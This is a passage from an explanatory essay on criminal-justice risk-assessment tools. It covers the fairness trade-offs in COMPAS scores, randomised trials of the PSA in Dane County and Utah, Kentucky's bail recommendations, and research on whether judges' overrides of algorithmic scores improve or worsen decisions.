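Both sides' main figures were roughly right, and a simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B will reoffend. A tool sorts everyone into a high band, where 60% reoffend, and a low band, where 20% do. The tool passes Northpointe's test because these rates are the same in both groups.

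First we need the number of people in each band. If *h* people in Group A are in the high band, then 60% of *h* plus 20% of everyone else must add up to 500 reoffenders:

0.6*h* + 0.2(1,000 − *h*) = 500

This gives 0.4*h* = 300, so *h* is 750. In Group B the total is 300 reoffenders, so 0.4*h* = 100 and *h* is 250. The rest follows from the rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 750 | 250 |
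| … who reoffend (60%) | 450 | 150 |
| … who do not | 300 | 100 |
| Low band | 250 | 750 |
| … who reoffend (20%) | 50 | 150 |
| … who do not | 200 | 600 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **300 of 500 = 60%** | **100 of 700 = 14%** |

A person in Group A who would not have reoffended is about four times as likely to be placed in the high band as a similar person in Group B. The opposite error is more common in Group B, where the tool puts 150 of 300 reoffenders (50%) in the low band, compared with 50 of 500 (10%) in Group A. This is the same pattern as in Broward County, and it appears here even though the tool did not use group membership.

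Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into a formula:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of people in the high band who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool puts in the low band. For Group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same *v* but different *p*, they must differ in the false positive rate, in *m*, or in both.

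We could instead require equal error rates. Suppose that in both groups the tool wrongly put 30% of non-reoffenders in the high band and 30% of reoffenders in the low band. Group A's high band would then hold 350 reoffenders and 150 others, and Group B's would hold 210 of each. A high score would mean a 70% risk of reoffending in Group A and a 50% risk in Group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

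Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. They considered three conditions for scores that give a probability: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders across groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders across groups. A method can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if it predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations is close to true. The proof applies to any way of assigning risks, so the conflict would remain if judges made their own estimates without an algorithm.

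When reoffending rates differ between racial groups, a score whose labels mean the same for everyone must produce some gap in errors. But the proof does not show that the gap has to be as large as the one COMPAS produced in Broward County, so it is not a full defense of COMPAS.

### Which test matters

Northpointe and Flores and colleagues focus on what a judge can infer from a score. If defendants with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their race, a judge who does not know which of them will reoffend has no reason to treat them differently. On this view, different average scores for Black and white defendants reflect different rates of rearrest, not a fault in the tool.

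ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and compared their scores by race. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this is also a natural way to judge fairness, because non-reoffenders in one group have done nothing to deserve consistently higher scores than those in another. Chouldechova shows that when higher scores bring harsher treatment, this gap leads to unequal punishment. Suppose a court jailed everyone with a medium or high score for 30 days and released everyone else. At the Broward rates, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend an average of 13.4 days in jail, and white defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend 7. The difference is the length of the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

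A county could lower a tool's false positive rate by arresting more low-risk people, though. Suppose police began arresting another 500 people in Group A for trivial offenses, each with a 20% risk of reoffending and all scored as low risk. Of these, 400 would not reoffend. The false positive rate would fall from 60% to 33% (300 of 900), yet the tool would treat the original 1,000 people as before. Calibration is therefore the better test of whether a tool uses evidence in the same way for everyone.

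The false positive rate is more useful for deciding what should follow from a high score. A 22-point gap does little harm if a high score leads to a text message reminding someone of a court date. If it leads to jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend are jailed about twice as often as white defendants who would not reoffend. A better-calibrated score would not remove that gap, but a county can choose a milder consequence.

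The case for calibration also depends on how well arrests reflect behaviour. In defending its tool, Northpointe attributes the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants, 43% against 30% in the corrected data, to how they behaved. To the extent that the difference comes from where police patrol and whom they stop, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the danger that Black defendants pose.

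## Do judges follow the scores?

Judges often depart from the scores, and showing them a score usually changes only a small share of their decisions. The biggest change came in Kentucky, when the legislature attached a recommendation to scores that judges already had. Much of that effect disappeared within a few years.

A judge whose decision matches the score might have made the same decision without it. The most reliable way to measure the score's influence is to show it to judges in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the others.

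### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first randomised trial of this kind. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe it, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff worked out PSA scores for all of them. The court commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them for even-numbered cases, but not for odd-numbered ones. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group or the other. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

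*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares decisions with recommendations in 1,891 of the early cases. The decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the commissioner had the printout and 69.9% of the time when the commissioner didn't. Seeing the recommendation raised the match rate by only 5.6 percentage points, give or take about four.

The commissioner went against the recommendation in about 30 of every 100 decisions when it was hidden and about 25 when it was visible. Showing the printout therefore reduced disagreements by just under a fifth. Automation bias may explain only some of that reduction, since the printout also listed facts about a person's record that the commissioner might otherwise have missed.

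The commissioner was about as lenient overall with the printout as without it, giving signature bonds in 705 of 948 cases with it and 705 of 943 without it. The printout did slightly change who had to pay cash bail. When the commissioner overrode the recommendation, it was usually to be more lenient. With the printout, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 162 people for whom the framework recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 70 for whom it recommended a signature bond.

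In their final report, which covers the whole trial, Danser and colleagues also found modest changes. One of the clearer changes was among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like Sam when he has a pending charge. The share of them who got a signature bond was 58% without the printout and 45% with it. Most of that drop was offset by a rise in bail of $500 or less, from 19% of these cases to 30%.

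None of this measurably changed later outcomes. During the follow-up, 28% of the printout group and 27% of the other group had a new arrest or citation. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed hearings, new violent crime, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. Their best guesses are that bail itself did little to change behaviour and that the PSA did not distinguish well between higher- and lower-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores.

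The small number of changed decisions is probably part of the explanation too. If the printout changed about one decision in 18, and one in five of those changes prevented an arrest, the overall arrest rate would fall by only about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

In data from the trial's first year, Imai, Jiang and colleagues found that the printout may have made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. They call this evidence only suggestive.

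Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that trials designed like this one may give a misleading picture of how judges would use a score if they had one in every case. Because people like to decide consistently, a commissioner who gets a printout in only half the cases may stick to a method that works without one, and pay it less attention than someone who always has it. The objection is reasonable, especially because one commissioner heard most of the cases. According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council, the county planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, so its influence there may now be stronger than the trial found. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners still don't have to follow it.

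### Paper decisions in Utah

Automation bias seems more likely in Utah, where judges make the first decision about release without a hearing or any argument from either side's lawyer. They log in to an online system, read the charges and the officer's probable-cause statement, search the person's criminal history if they choose to, and enter a decision. They review the grounds for the arrest at the same time. These conditions ought to make it tempting to follow a ready-made recommendation.

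Imai, Shin and colleagues describe a randomised trial in the Utah counties of Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber. They assigned defendants rather than cases to the two groups, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Their analysis covers each person's first arrest, 9,855 cases in all. It leaves out some people with records from other states because Utah's software could not read those records. "Release" here means the judge did not require cash bail, so some people counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

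Judges released 28% of the people for whom the PSA recommended release when they had the score, and 20% when they did not. These rates come from results reported as shares of all cases in each group. Without the score, judges released 13.3% of all defendants in line with the PSA's recommendation and required bail from another 52.7% for whom it recommended release, so they released 13.3 of every 66 people with a release recommendation. With the score, they released 18 of every 64.1. Each group had more than 3,000 people with a release recommendation, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

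The same calculation for everyone in the two trials gives these results:

| Court | Recommendation | Released without cash bail, score withheld | Released without cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | Release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Anything else | 15% | 16% |

Judges in Utah often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. When shown recommendations for release, they still required bail from 72% of the people concerned. Their decisions went against the recommendation in about 58% of cases when they could not see it and 52% when they could, so seeing it reduced disagreements by only about a tenth. These figures don't show whether the judges were right to disagree.

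The figures also show that the judges' own assessments of risk had little in common with the PSA's. When judges did not see the score, they released 20% of the people the PSA recommended for release and 15% of everyone else. Seeing the score widened that gap from five percentage points to 12, almost entirely because judges released more of the people the PSA recommended for release.

In the Dane County trial, the recommendation was usually harsher than the commissioner's decision, while in the Utah trial the judge's decision was usually harsher than the recommendation. Both places use the same points, so the difference comes from their local rules for recommendations and the habits of their courts.

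### What a recommendation adds to a score

In both trials, judges received the scores and the recommendation together, so the results cannot show which of the two mattered. Kentucky's 2011 law makes it possible to separate them, because the state added recommendations to a score judges were already using. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. The recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail took effect on June 8, 2011. A judge who disagreed only had to give the pretrial officer a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk."

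The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. The legislature's cut-off covered scores below 14, while one that matched what judges were already doing would have covered only scores below 4.

After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. This helps to rule out a general shift towards leniency, which would have shown up in both groups.

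A complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already been considering it by comparing the treatment of defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in treatment was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases.

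Comparing defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk shows the effect of the recommendation. Under the law, defendants with 13 points were recommended for release without money bail, while those with 14 were not. The gap in their release rates was 6.5 percentage points before the law, when only their labels and records differed, and 12.7 percentage points afterwards. After adjusting for judges who had not used the labels before, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% for people near the line. This is a large relative increase from a low base, as only about 16% of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail.

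A simpler check gave a similar result. It was limited to people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no missed hearings, convictions, pending cases or other risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added no information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

### Why a recommendation might work

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives the judge someone to share the blame with. In the model behind it, judges care about the damage to their own reputation. Releasing someone is costly if that person then misses court or commits a crime. Setting money bail is costly only if the person ends up in jail. If the person pays, goes free and commits a crime, the judge looks right to have been strict. The judge therefore sets money bail when

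*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the person will miss court or be rearrested if released, and *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the person in jail. *M* measures how bad it is for the judge when a release goes wrong, and *D* measures how bad it is for the judge to jail someone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is 50%, *D* is 1 and *M* is 5. The judge will demand money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can then blame the legislature if a release goes wrong, so *M* falls to 2.5. The judge will now demand money only from people whose risk is above 20%, even though neither the defendants nor the judge's opinion of them has changed.

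The findings fit this account better than the idea that recommendations influence judges only by giving them information, because most judges already had the information. But the findings don't prove that judges were thinking about blame. Some may have followed the recommendation because they felt they owed the legislature's wishes some respect, and court records don't show why they did so. Albright offers some anecdotes in support of the blame explanation. For example, during New York's bail reforms, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

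If Albright is right, a judge may follow a recommendation despite serious doubts about it because doing so is safer for the judge. This is a different problem from automation bias, and training judges to be more sceptical of algorithms would do little to solve it.

The same incentive can make judges harsher. If the recommendation is for bail, a judge who releases someone takes on more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal over a low bail for someone who then committed a deadly crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not fit the person's risk assessment. Recommendations also seem to matter in immigration detention. When the federal immigration agency dropped release recommendations from its risk tool, release rates fell by half, although the agency changed the tool's predictions at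 the same time.

### Early effects that faded

Albright's data end in 2013, too early to show how long the effect in Kentucky lasted. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* evaluates the state's use of pretrial scores over a longer period. The Intercept reports that the rate of release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

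The law got fewer people out of jail than these figures might suggest. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

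In Travis County, Texas, the effect was smaller and faded faster. The county introduced risk scores all at once, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares cases from just before and just after the change. Defendants in the two groups should have been much alike. Release on a bond that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

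In Kentucky and Travis County, the influence of the scores weakened over time. If automation bias were the main influence on judges, one might expect them to rely on a score more as they got used to it. One possible reason for the decline is that people become less willing to follow an algorithm as they see it make mistakes, as Raji and Liu suggest. Doctors, for instance, begin to ignore an alarm after it has gone off wrongly a few times.

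Bail judges see only the mistakes that come from leniency, so a tool that mostly recommends release will tend to lose their trust even if its advice is good. This plausibly explains the fading, but neither study tested it.

### New York City's judges

New York City's own tool estimates how likely people are to return to court. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence all receive the result before the first hearing. The tool recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

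The tool recommended release for 88% of people. Judges followed that recommendation for 83% of those charged with misdemeanors, 51% of those charged with nonviolent felonies and 30% of those charged with violent felonies. They set bail or ordered remand in 41% of the violent felony cases where the tool had recommended release. New York judges may set bail only to ensure that a person returns to court, and Goh and colleagues note that people charged with violent felonies are not less likely to return.

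There was no comparison group without the tool, so these figures do not show how much it influenced judges. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may never have looked at it. The 83% for misdemeanors could be mostly coincidence, like most of the agreement in Dane County. It may also partly reflect the state's bail reform, which leaves people charged with violent felonies more likely to face bail than others.

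Differences between the boroughs also suggest that local habits influence judges more than the tool does. When the tool recommended release in nonviolent felony cases, judges granted it 72% of the time in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn, and 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also more likely than others to release people when the tool recommended against it, so they probably agreed with its release recommendations more often because they generally prefer release. In Queens, agreement in violent felony cases fell from 38% to 27% between 2021 and 2023.

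### Racial gaps in overrides

A tool can make similar recommendations for each racial group and still leave unequal results, because judges choose when to depart from it. In New York City the tool recommended release for 87% of Black people, 88% of Hispanic people and 85% of white people. Goh and colleagues found that judges followed these recommendations unevenly. Among people charged with violent felonies who had a release recommendation, the decisions were:

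| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Given bail or remand | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The rest mostly got supervised release. When Goh and colleagues accounted for other differences between the cases, the gap between Black and white people in release fell from 17 percentage points to nine, and the gap in bail from 15 points to six.

The study attributes the racial gap to judges giving too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing. The tool had already counted both, so a judge who overrode its recommendation because of an old conviction was counting that conviction twice. This probably explains part of the gap, but much of it remains after the adjustment. The rest could come from racial bias or from case details missing from the data, and the study cannot separate the two.

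Kentucky's judges also overrode recommendations unequally by race. The Intercept describes 2019 research finding that they were more likely to set money bail for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with moderate scores, even though the law recommended release for both. Stevenson thinks judges treated "moderate" as close to low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black. Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This suggests that the disparity wasn't only due to Black defendants having higher scores within the moderate band, which ran from 6 to 13 points.

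These gaps complicate the case for human discretion. An override lets a judge correct a score that doesn't account for something about a person, but in both places judges used overrides in a way that left Black defendants benefiting less than white defendants from lenient recommendations. In Dane County, however, where the commissioner mostly overrode recommendations to be more lenient, the trial found that showing the score made no significant difference to racial fairness.

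### Why people set algorithms aside

Judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a risk tool for sentencing, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), which drew on 23 interviews. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes them as using scores strategically to manage competing pressures. A score can make a decision look more legitimate, but relying on an error-prone score can make the court look worse.

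Judges who use a risk tool selectively can cancel out its intended benefits. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores. But the judges also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than reducing risk. The study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

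Lawyers can be just as reluctant to use algorithms. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had said they were interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentencing.

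Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons why the defenders were reluctant to use the software. They were used to their way of working and doubted that the software would help enough to justify changing it. Some did not trust an algorithm that lacked information they had about a case, even when its predictions were better than theirs. Ethical questions about how to design the algorithm also put some people off.

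The experiment is only indirect evidence about judges. The software predicted sentences rather than reoffending, and the defenders had to choose to use it, whereas judges receive a PSA printout with the case file. But the experiment does show that professionals may not rely on a tool even when it is accurate and they are interested in it.

### Longer use, heavier workloads and written advice

There is little evidence on how scores affect judges' habits over the long term. Dane County's trial lasted two and a half years, but the commissioner kept deciding half of all cases without the score, and so kept practicing that skill. In Kentucky and Texas, where the effects faded, the judges had worked for years without the new recommendations or scores and could return to their old habits. A judge who joins a court where every file contains a recommendation may never learn to decide without one.

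Judges with heavy workloads might rely more on a score because they are tired or hurried, but none of these studies varied the number of cases that judges had to decide. Raji and Liu suggest that the opposite can happen with high-risk warnings, because a court with limited capacity cannot act on all of them and may start to disregard them. Both trials also concerned bail, and parole board members who spend a few minutes on each file may respond differently.

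Whether judges follow the advice may depend most on its form. A PSA printout contains three results, nine facts and a recommendation. It offers no argument about the individual, so a judge who notices something unusual in the case has an obvious reason to set it aside. Some of the public defenders distrusted their software for the same reason. A language model could read the officer's statement, discuss the details the judge had noticed in a few paragraphs, and explain why they do not change the recommendation. A judge would find that harder to dismiss and might be less inclined to check it. The trials in Dane County and Utah tested reactions to a score sheet, so their reassuring results may not apply to written explanations.

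## Would decisions improve if judges followed the scores more often?

Decisions would probably improve in some courts, mainly where judges now reject advice to release people. Research in two large cities found that algorithms identified risky defendants better than judges usually did. In Dane County, however, always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the commissioner to decide.

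### One rule or twenty-one

The argument for more automation starts from how judges decide now. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each, a magistrate heard from both sides, then chose between cash bail and a personal bond, which requires no money up front. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a short decision tree that would reproduce the decisions from facts such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, a tree with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of decisions.

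The magistrates did not all follow the same rule, though. In similar cases, a magistrate's decision matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but matched another magistrate's only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

On this view, Harris County already decides by formula, but it uses 21 unpublished formulas, and which one applies depends on the magistrate on duty. A defendant cannot challenge a rule that exists only in a magistrate's head. A score would apply the same rule to everyone. If it also predicted behaviour better than the magistrates, overriding it would tend to make decisions worse, by jailing someone who would have behaved or releasing someone who would not.

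The finding that magistrates follow simple rules is weaker than it looks. They refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would predict their decisions nearly as well as many of the trees. Manchanda and colleagues also set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. They read the files for a sample of these, and every one involved a recording error, charges from outside the county or some detail missing from the data, and such details are the usual reason for having a human decide.

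The disagreement between magistrates is harder to defend. A rule based on the score would remove it, but so would a rule that jailed everyone, so the case for automation depends on showing that following the score gives better results.

### The selective labels problem

To show that a judge was wrong to jail someone, a researcher needs to know what that person would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes get into the data, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem.

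Suppose 200 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 100 and jails the other 100, and 20 of the people released commit a new crime. A researcher might assume that 20 of the people jailed would also have committed a new crime, because their scores were the same. The judge would then seem to have jailed 80 people who would not have committed one.

But the judge may have known something that the records leave out, and the court's data would be the same whether or not this was true. Perhaps the people in jail had threatened witnesses, and 60 of them would have committed a crime if released, three times as many as the researcher expected. Or perhaps the judge just disliked how they looked, and the researcher's estimate of 20 is about right.

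Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw the same distinction in general terms. Judges can see useful things that a score ignores, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but irrelevant things such as fatigue also affect them. Whether overriding a score helps depends on which has more influence.

### What lenient judges reveal

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see a similar mix of defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this fact in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City.

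Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 80. An algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and we treat them as if the court had jailed them too. That leaves 80 people, the same number the strict judge released, and we know how each of them behaved because the lenient judge did release them. If 8 of them missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did.

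The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the city's records. In their simulations, following its ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city could not get both of these maximum reductions at once, but it could choose a smaller reduction in each. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York's judges were supposed to consider.

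Both figures are upper limits from a simulation in which every judge follows the scores. No outcomes exist for people whom even lenient judges jailed, so the simulation assumes they would have behaved much like released people with similar records. The selective labels problem is smaller in this study than in a simple comparison, but it remains.

Another possible objection is that the judges had different priorities from the researchers. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test for this and applied it to New York City. It checks whether any level of strictness, combined with private information about defendants, could explain a judge's decisions. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, while at most 30% of those the judge jails from another group would have done so. If the judge has no other reason to treat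 the groups differently, no level of strictness can explain that pattern.

At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher, because the test catches only mistakes that a judge's private information could not explain. The data cannot rule out that the remaining judges had good reasons for their decisions.

### Scoring the overrides

The New York simulation tested a model that no court was using, whereas Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a real score. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode more than half of those recommendations and 12% of recommendations to release.

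Simply counting the overrides that went wrong would be unfair to lenient judges, who see more failures because they release more people. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge who released 80% of defendants is compared with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking but released a larger or smaller share of defendants would do exactly as well as the algorithm at that rate, so any difference must come from ranking people differently.

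Court records show only part of what would have happened under the algorithm, because some of the people it ranked as safe were in jail. To estimate the rest, the researchers took everyone below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extension was short at those scores.

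Angelova and colleagues found that, at the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The study's most surprising claim is that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The evidence for this is much weaker, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%. The claim depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest if released, compared with 15.9% of those judges did release. That would mean judges jailed people who were safer, on average, than the people they let go. But the 14.7% could easily be off by a point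 or two, so the judges may have been no worse than chance.

These figures also suggest that if a city released everyone, the rate of misconduct among the people released could fall. The number of incidents would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 people arrested, because more people would be free.

The results also do not show that judges should have followed the tool's advice to detain. The study's figures imply that between 20% and 30% of the people in that group would have missed court or had a new arrest. A judge who detained all of them would have jailed at least two people needlessly for each one who would have done either. Deciding whether that is worthwhile involves the same value judgment that a county makes when it chooses a cut-off.

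### What the better judges notice

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and the more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so their performance was not just luck.

To find out what they were doing differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. Both groups overrode the score about equally often and treated the facts that went into it in much the same way. They differed in how they used everything else:

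- Less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact said much about risk. They were readier to release people whom pretrial staff had flagged for reasons that did predict trouble, such as a threat to others.
- Less skilled judges set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points among defendants with the same score. More skilled judges more often ordered supervision or conditions dealing with drugs and alcohol.
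- When a defendant out on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, less skilled judges became harsher towards unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate barely moved.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more skilled ones also reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

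The estimates are too imprecise for a city to reliably identify its best judges and let only them override the score. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict skill. The only characteristic that did was a police career, and former officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group. Teaching judges what to ignore seems more practical, but the study did not test whether such training works.

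### Why Dane County came out differently

The interim data from Dane County include 943 cases in which the commissioner did not see the printout. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the county's framework recommended cash bail in 344 of them and the commissioner required it in 238. The commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the framework recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond.

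Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved on signature bonds, but we can still work out the best the framework could have done. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of the 195 people on signature bonds had a new arrest and 135 did not. Following the framework would have meant needless cash bail for those 135. It would have avoided at most 89 needless bail orders, if all 89 people would have had no new arrest on signature bonds. Overall, it would have added at least 46 needless orders.

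But the framework would also have required bail from the 60 who did have a new arrest. If it made no new mistakes with the 89, the comparison would be 46 extra needless bail orders against 60 fewer releases that ended in an arrest. The commissioner's decisions would be better overall if one needless bail order was at least 1.3 times as bad as one such release (60 divided by 46). If some of the 89 would have reoffended, the framework would compare even less well.

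The researchers used a more precise version of this reasoning, which also drew on the cases where the commissioner had the printout. They found that following the framework would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants, with no clear difference in the number of people released and then arrested again. In the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, they found the commissioner's decisions better than the framework's recommendations if a needless bail order was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that, they could not say which was better. They did not find the framework better at any weight they tried.

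The researchers also looked for kinds of cases in which the commissioner should defer. They found only cases with both a violence flag and fairly high scores, and the estimated benefit of deferring in these was tiny. These results are based on only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so they are less certain than the trial's final findings on arrests and missed hearings.

Machine learning seems to explain little of the contrast with New York, even though the New York model was custom-built and the PSA is a table of points. Angelova and colleagues tried a machine-learning model like New York's, and it reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points compared with their city's point system. With that model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

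A more important difference is the cut-off. The studies in the two large cities compared judges and algorithms at equal release rates, so they tested only which was better at ranking people by risk. The Dane County comparison used the county's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail about 45% more often than the commissioner did. Some of the needless bail therefore came from the county's strict table for turning scores into recommendations, not from the scores themselves.

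Whether a tool was built on local data probably matters too. The New York model was trained on that city's cases, and the mid-Atlantic city developed its tool using data on its own defendants and updated it several times. The PSA's point values are the same everywhere and may not have suited Dane County.

The decision-makers also differed. One commissioner heard most of the Dane County cases, sometimes with information from a defence lawyer. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a report before a hearing of less than five minutes. A skilled commissioner may outperform an algorithm that most judges cannot. A county would therefore have to compare its own tool with its own judges rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

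### When judges have other aims

Judges sometimes override a score for reasons other than the risk of reoffending. Virginia's judges used risk scores in sentencing, but reoffending did not measurably fall. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to how judges treated young people, who tend to get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. Judges regularly showed them leniency anyway, following a long tradition of punishing the young less because they are less to blame.

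A researcher who counted only reoffending would record judges' leniency toward young defendants as a mistake. Following the scores more closely might have prevented some crime in Virginia, but partly by keeping young people in prison longer because of their age. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly to avoid this difficulty, because the law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Their results are therefore a poor guide to sentencing, and perhaps to parole, where boards must also weigh the seriousness of the original crime.

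The most encouraging evidence on bail comes from Anwar and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They compared judges who often followed recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet the people who appeared before them were no more likely to reoffend. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among these judges. RAND projects that if the second group followed the recommendations more often, more people would go free and racial gaps would narrow, with no effect on public safety.

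This may be evidence for leniency more than for algorithms. A judge who released everyone would follow every recommendation to release without looking at the scores. Judges who overrode the advice often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, and the results suggest that this extra severity achieved little. Recommendations could still be useful to a county that wants more releases, since Kentucky's judges became more lenient, at least for a while, when the legislature advised it. But RAND's comparison provides no evidence for following a recommendation to detain.

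### Is risk the right thing to measure?

All these comparisons assume that courts should restrict the people most likely to get into trouble. But a risk score does not show whose behaviour bail would change. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would show this by sorting defendants into four groups.

The table shows two invented sets of 100 defendants:

| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
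| Safe: no new arrest either way | 55 | 79 |
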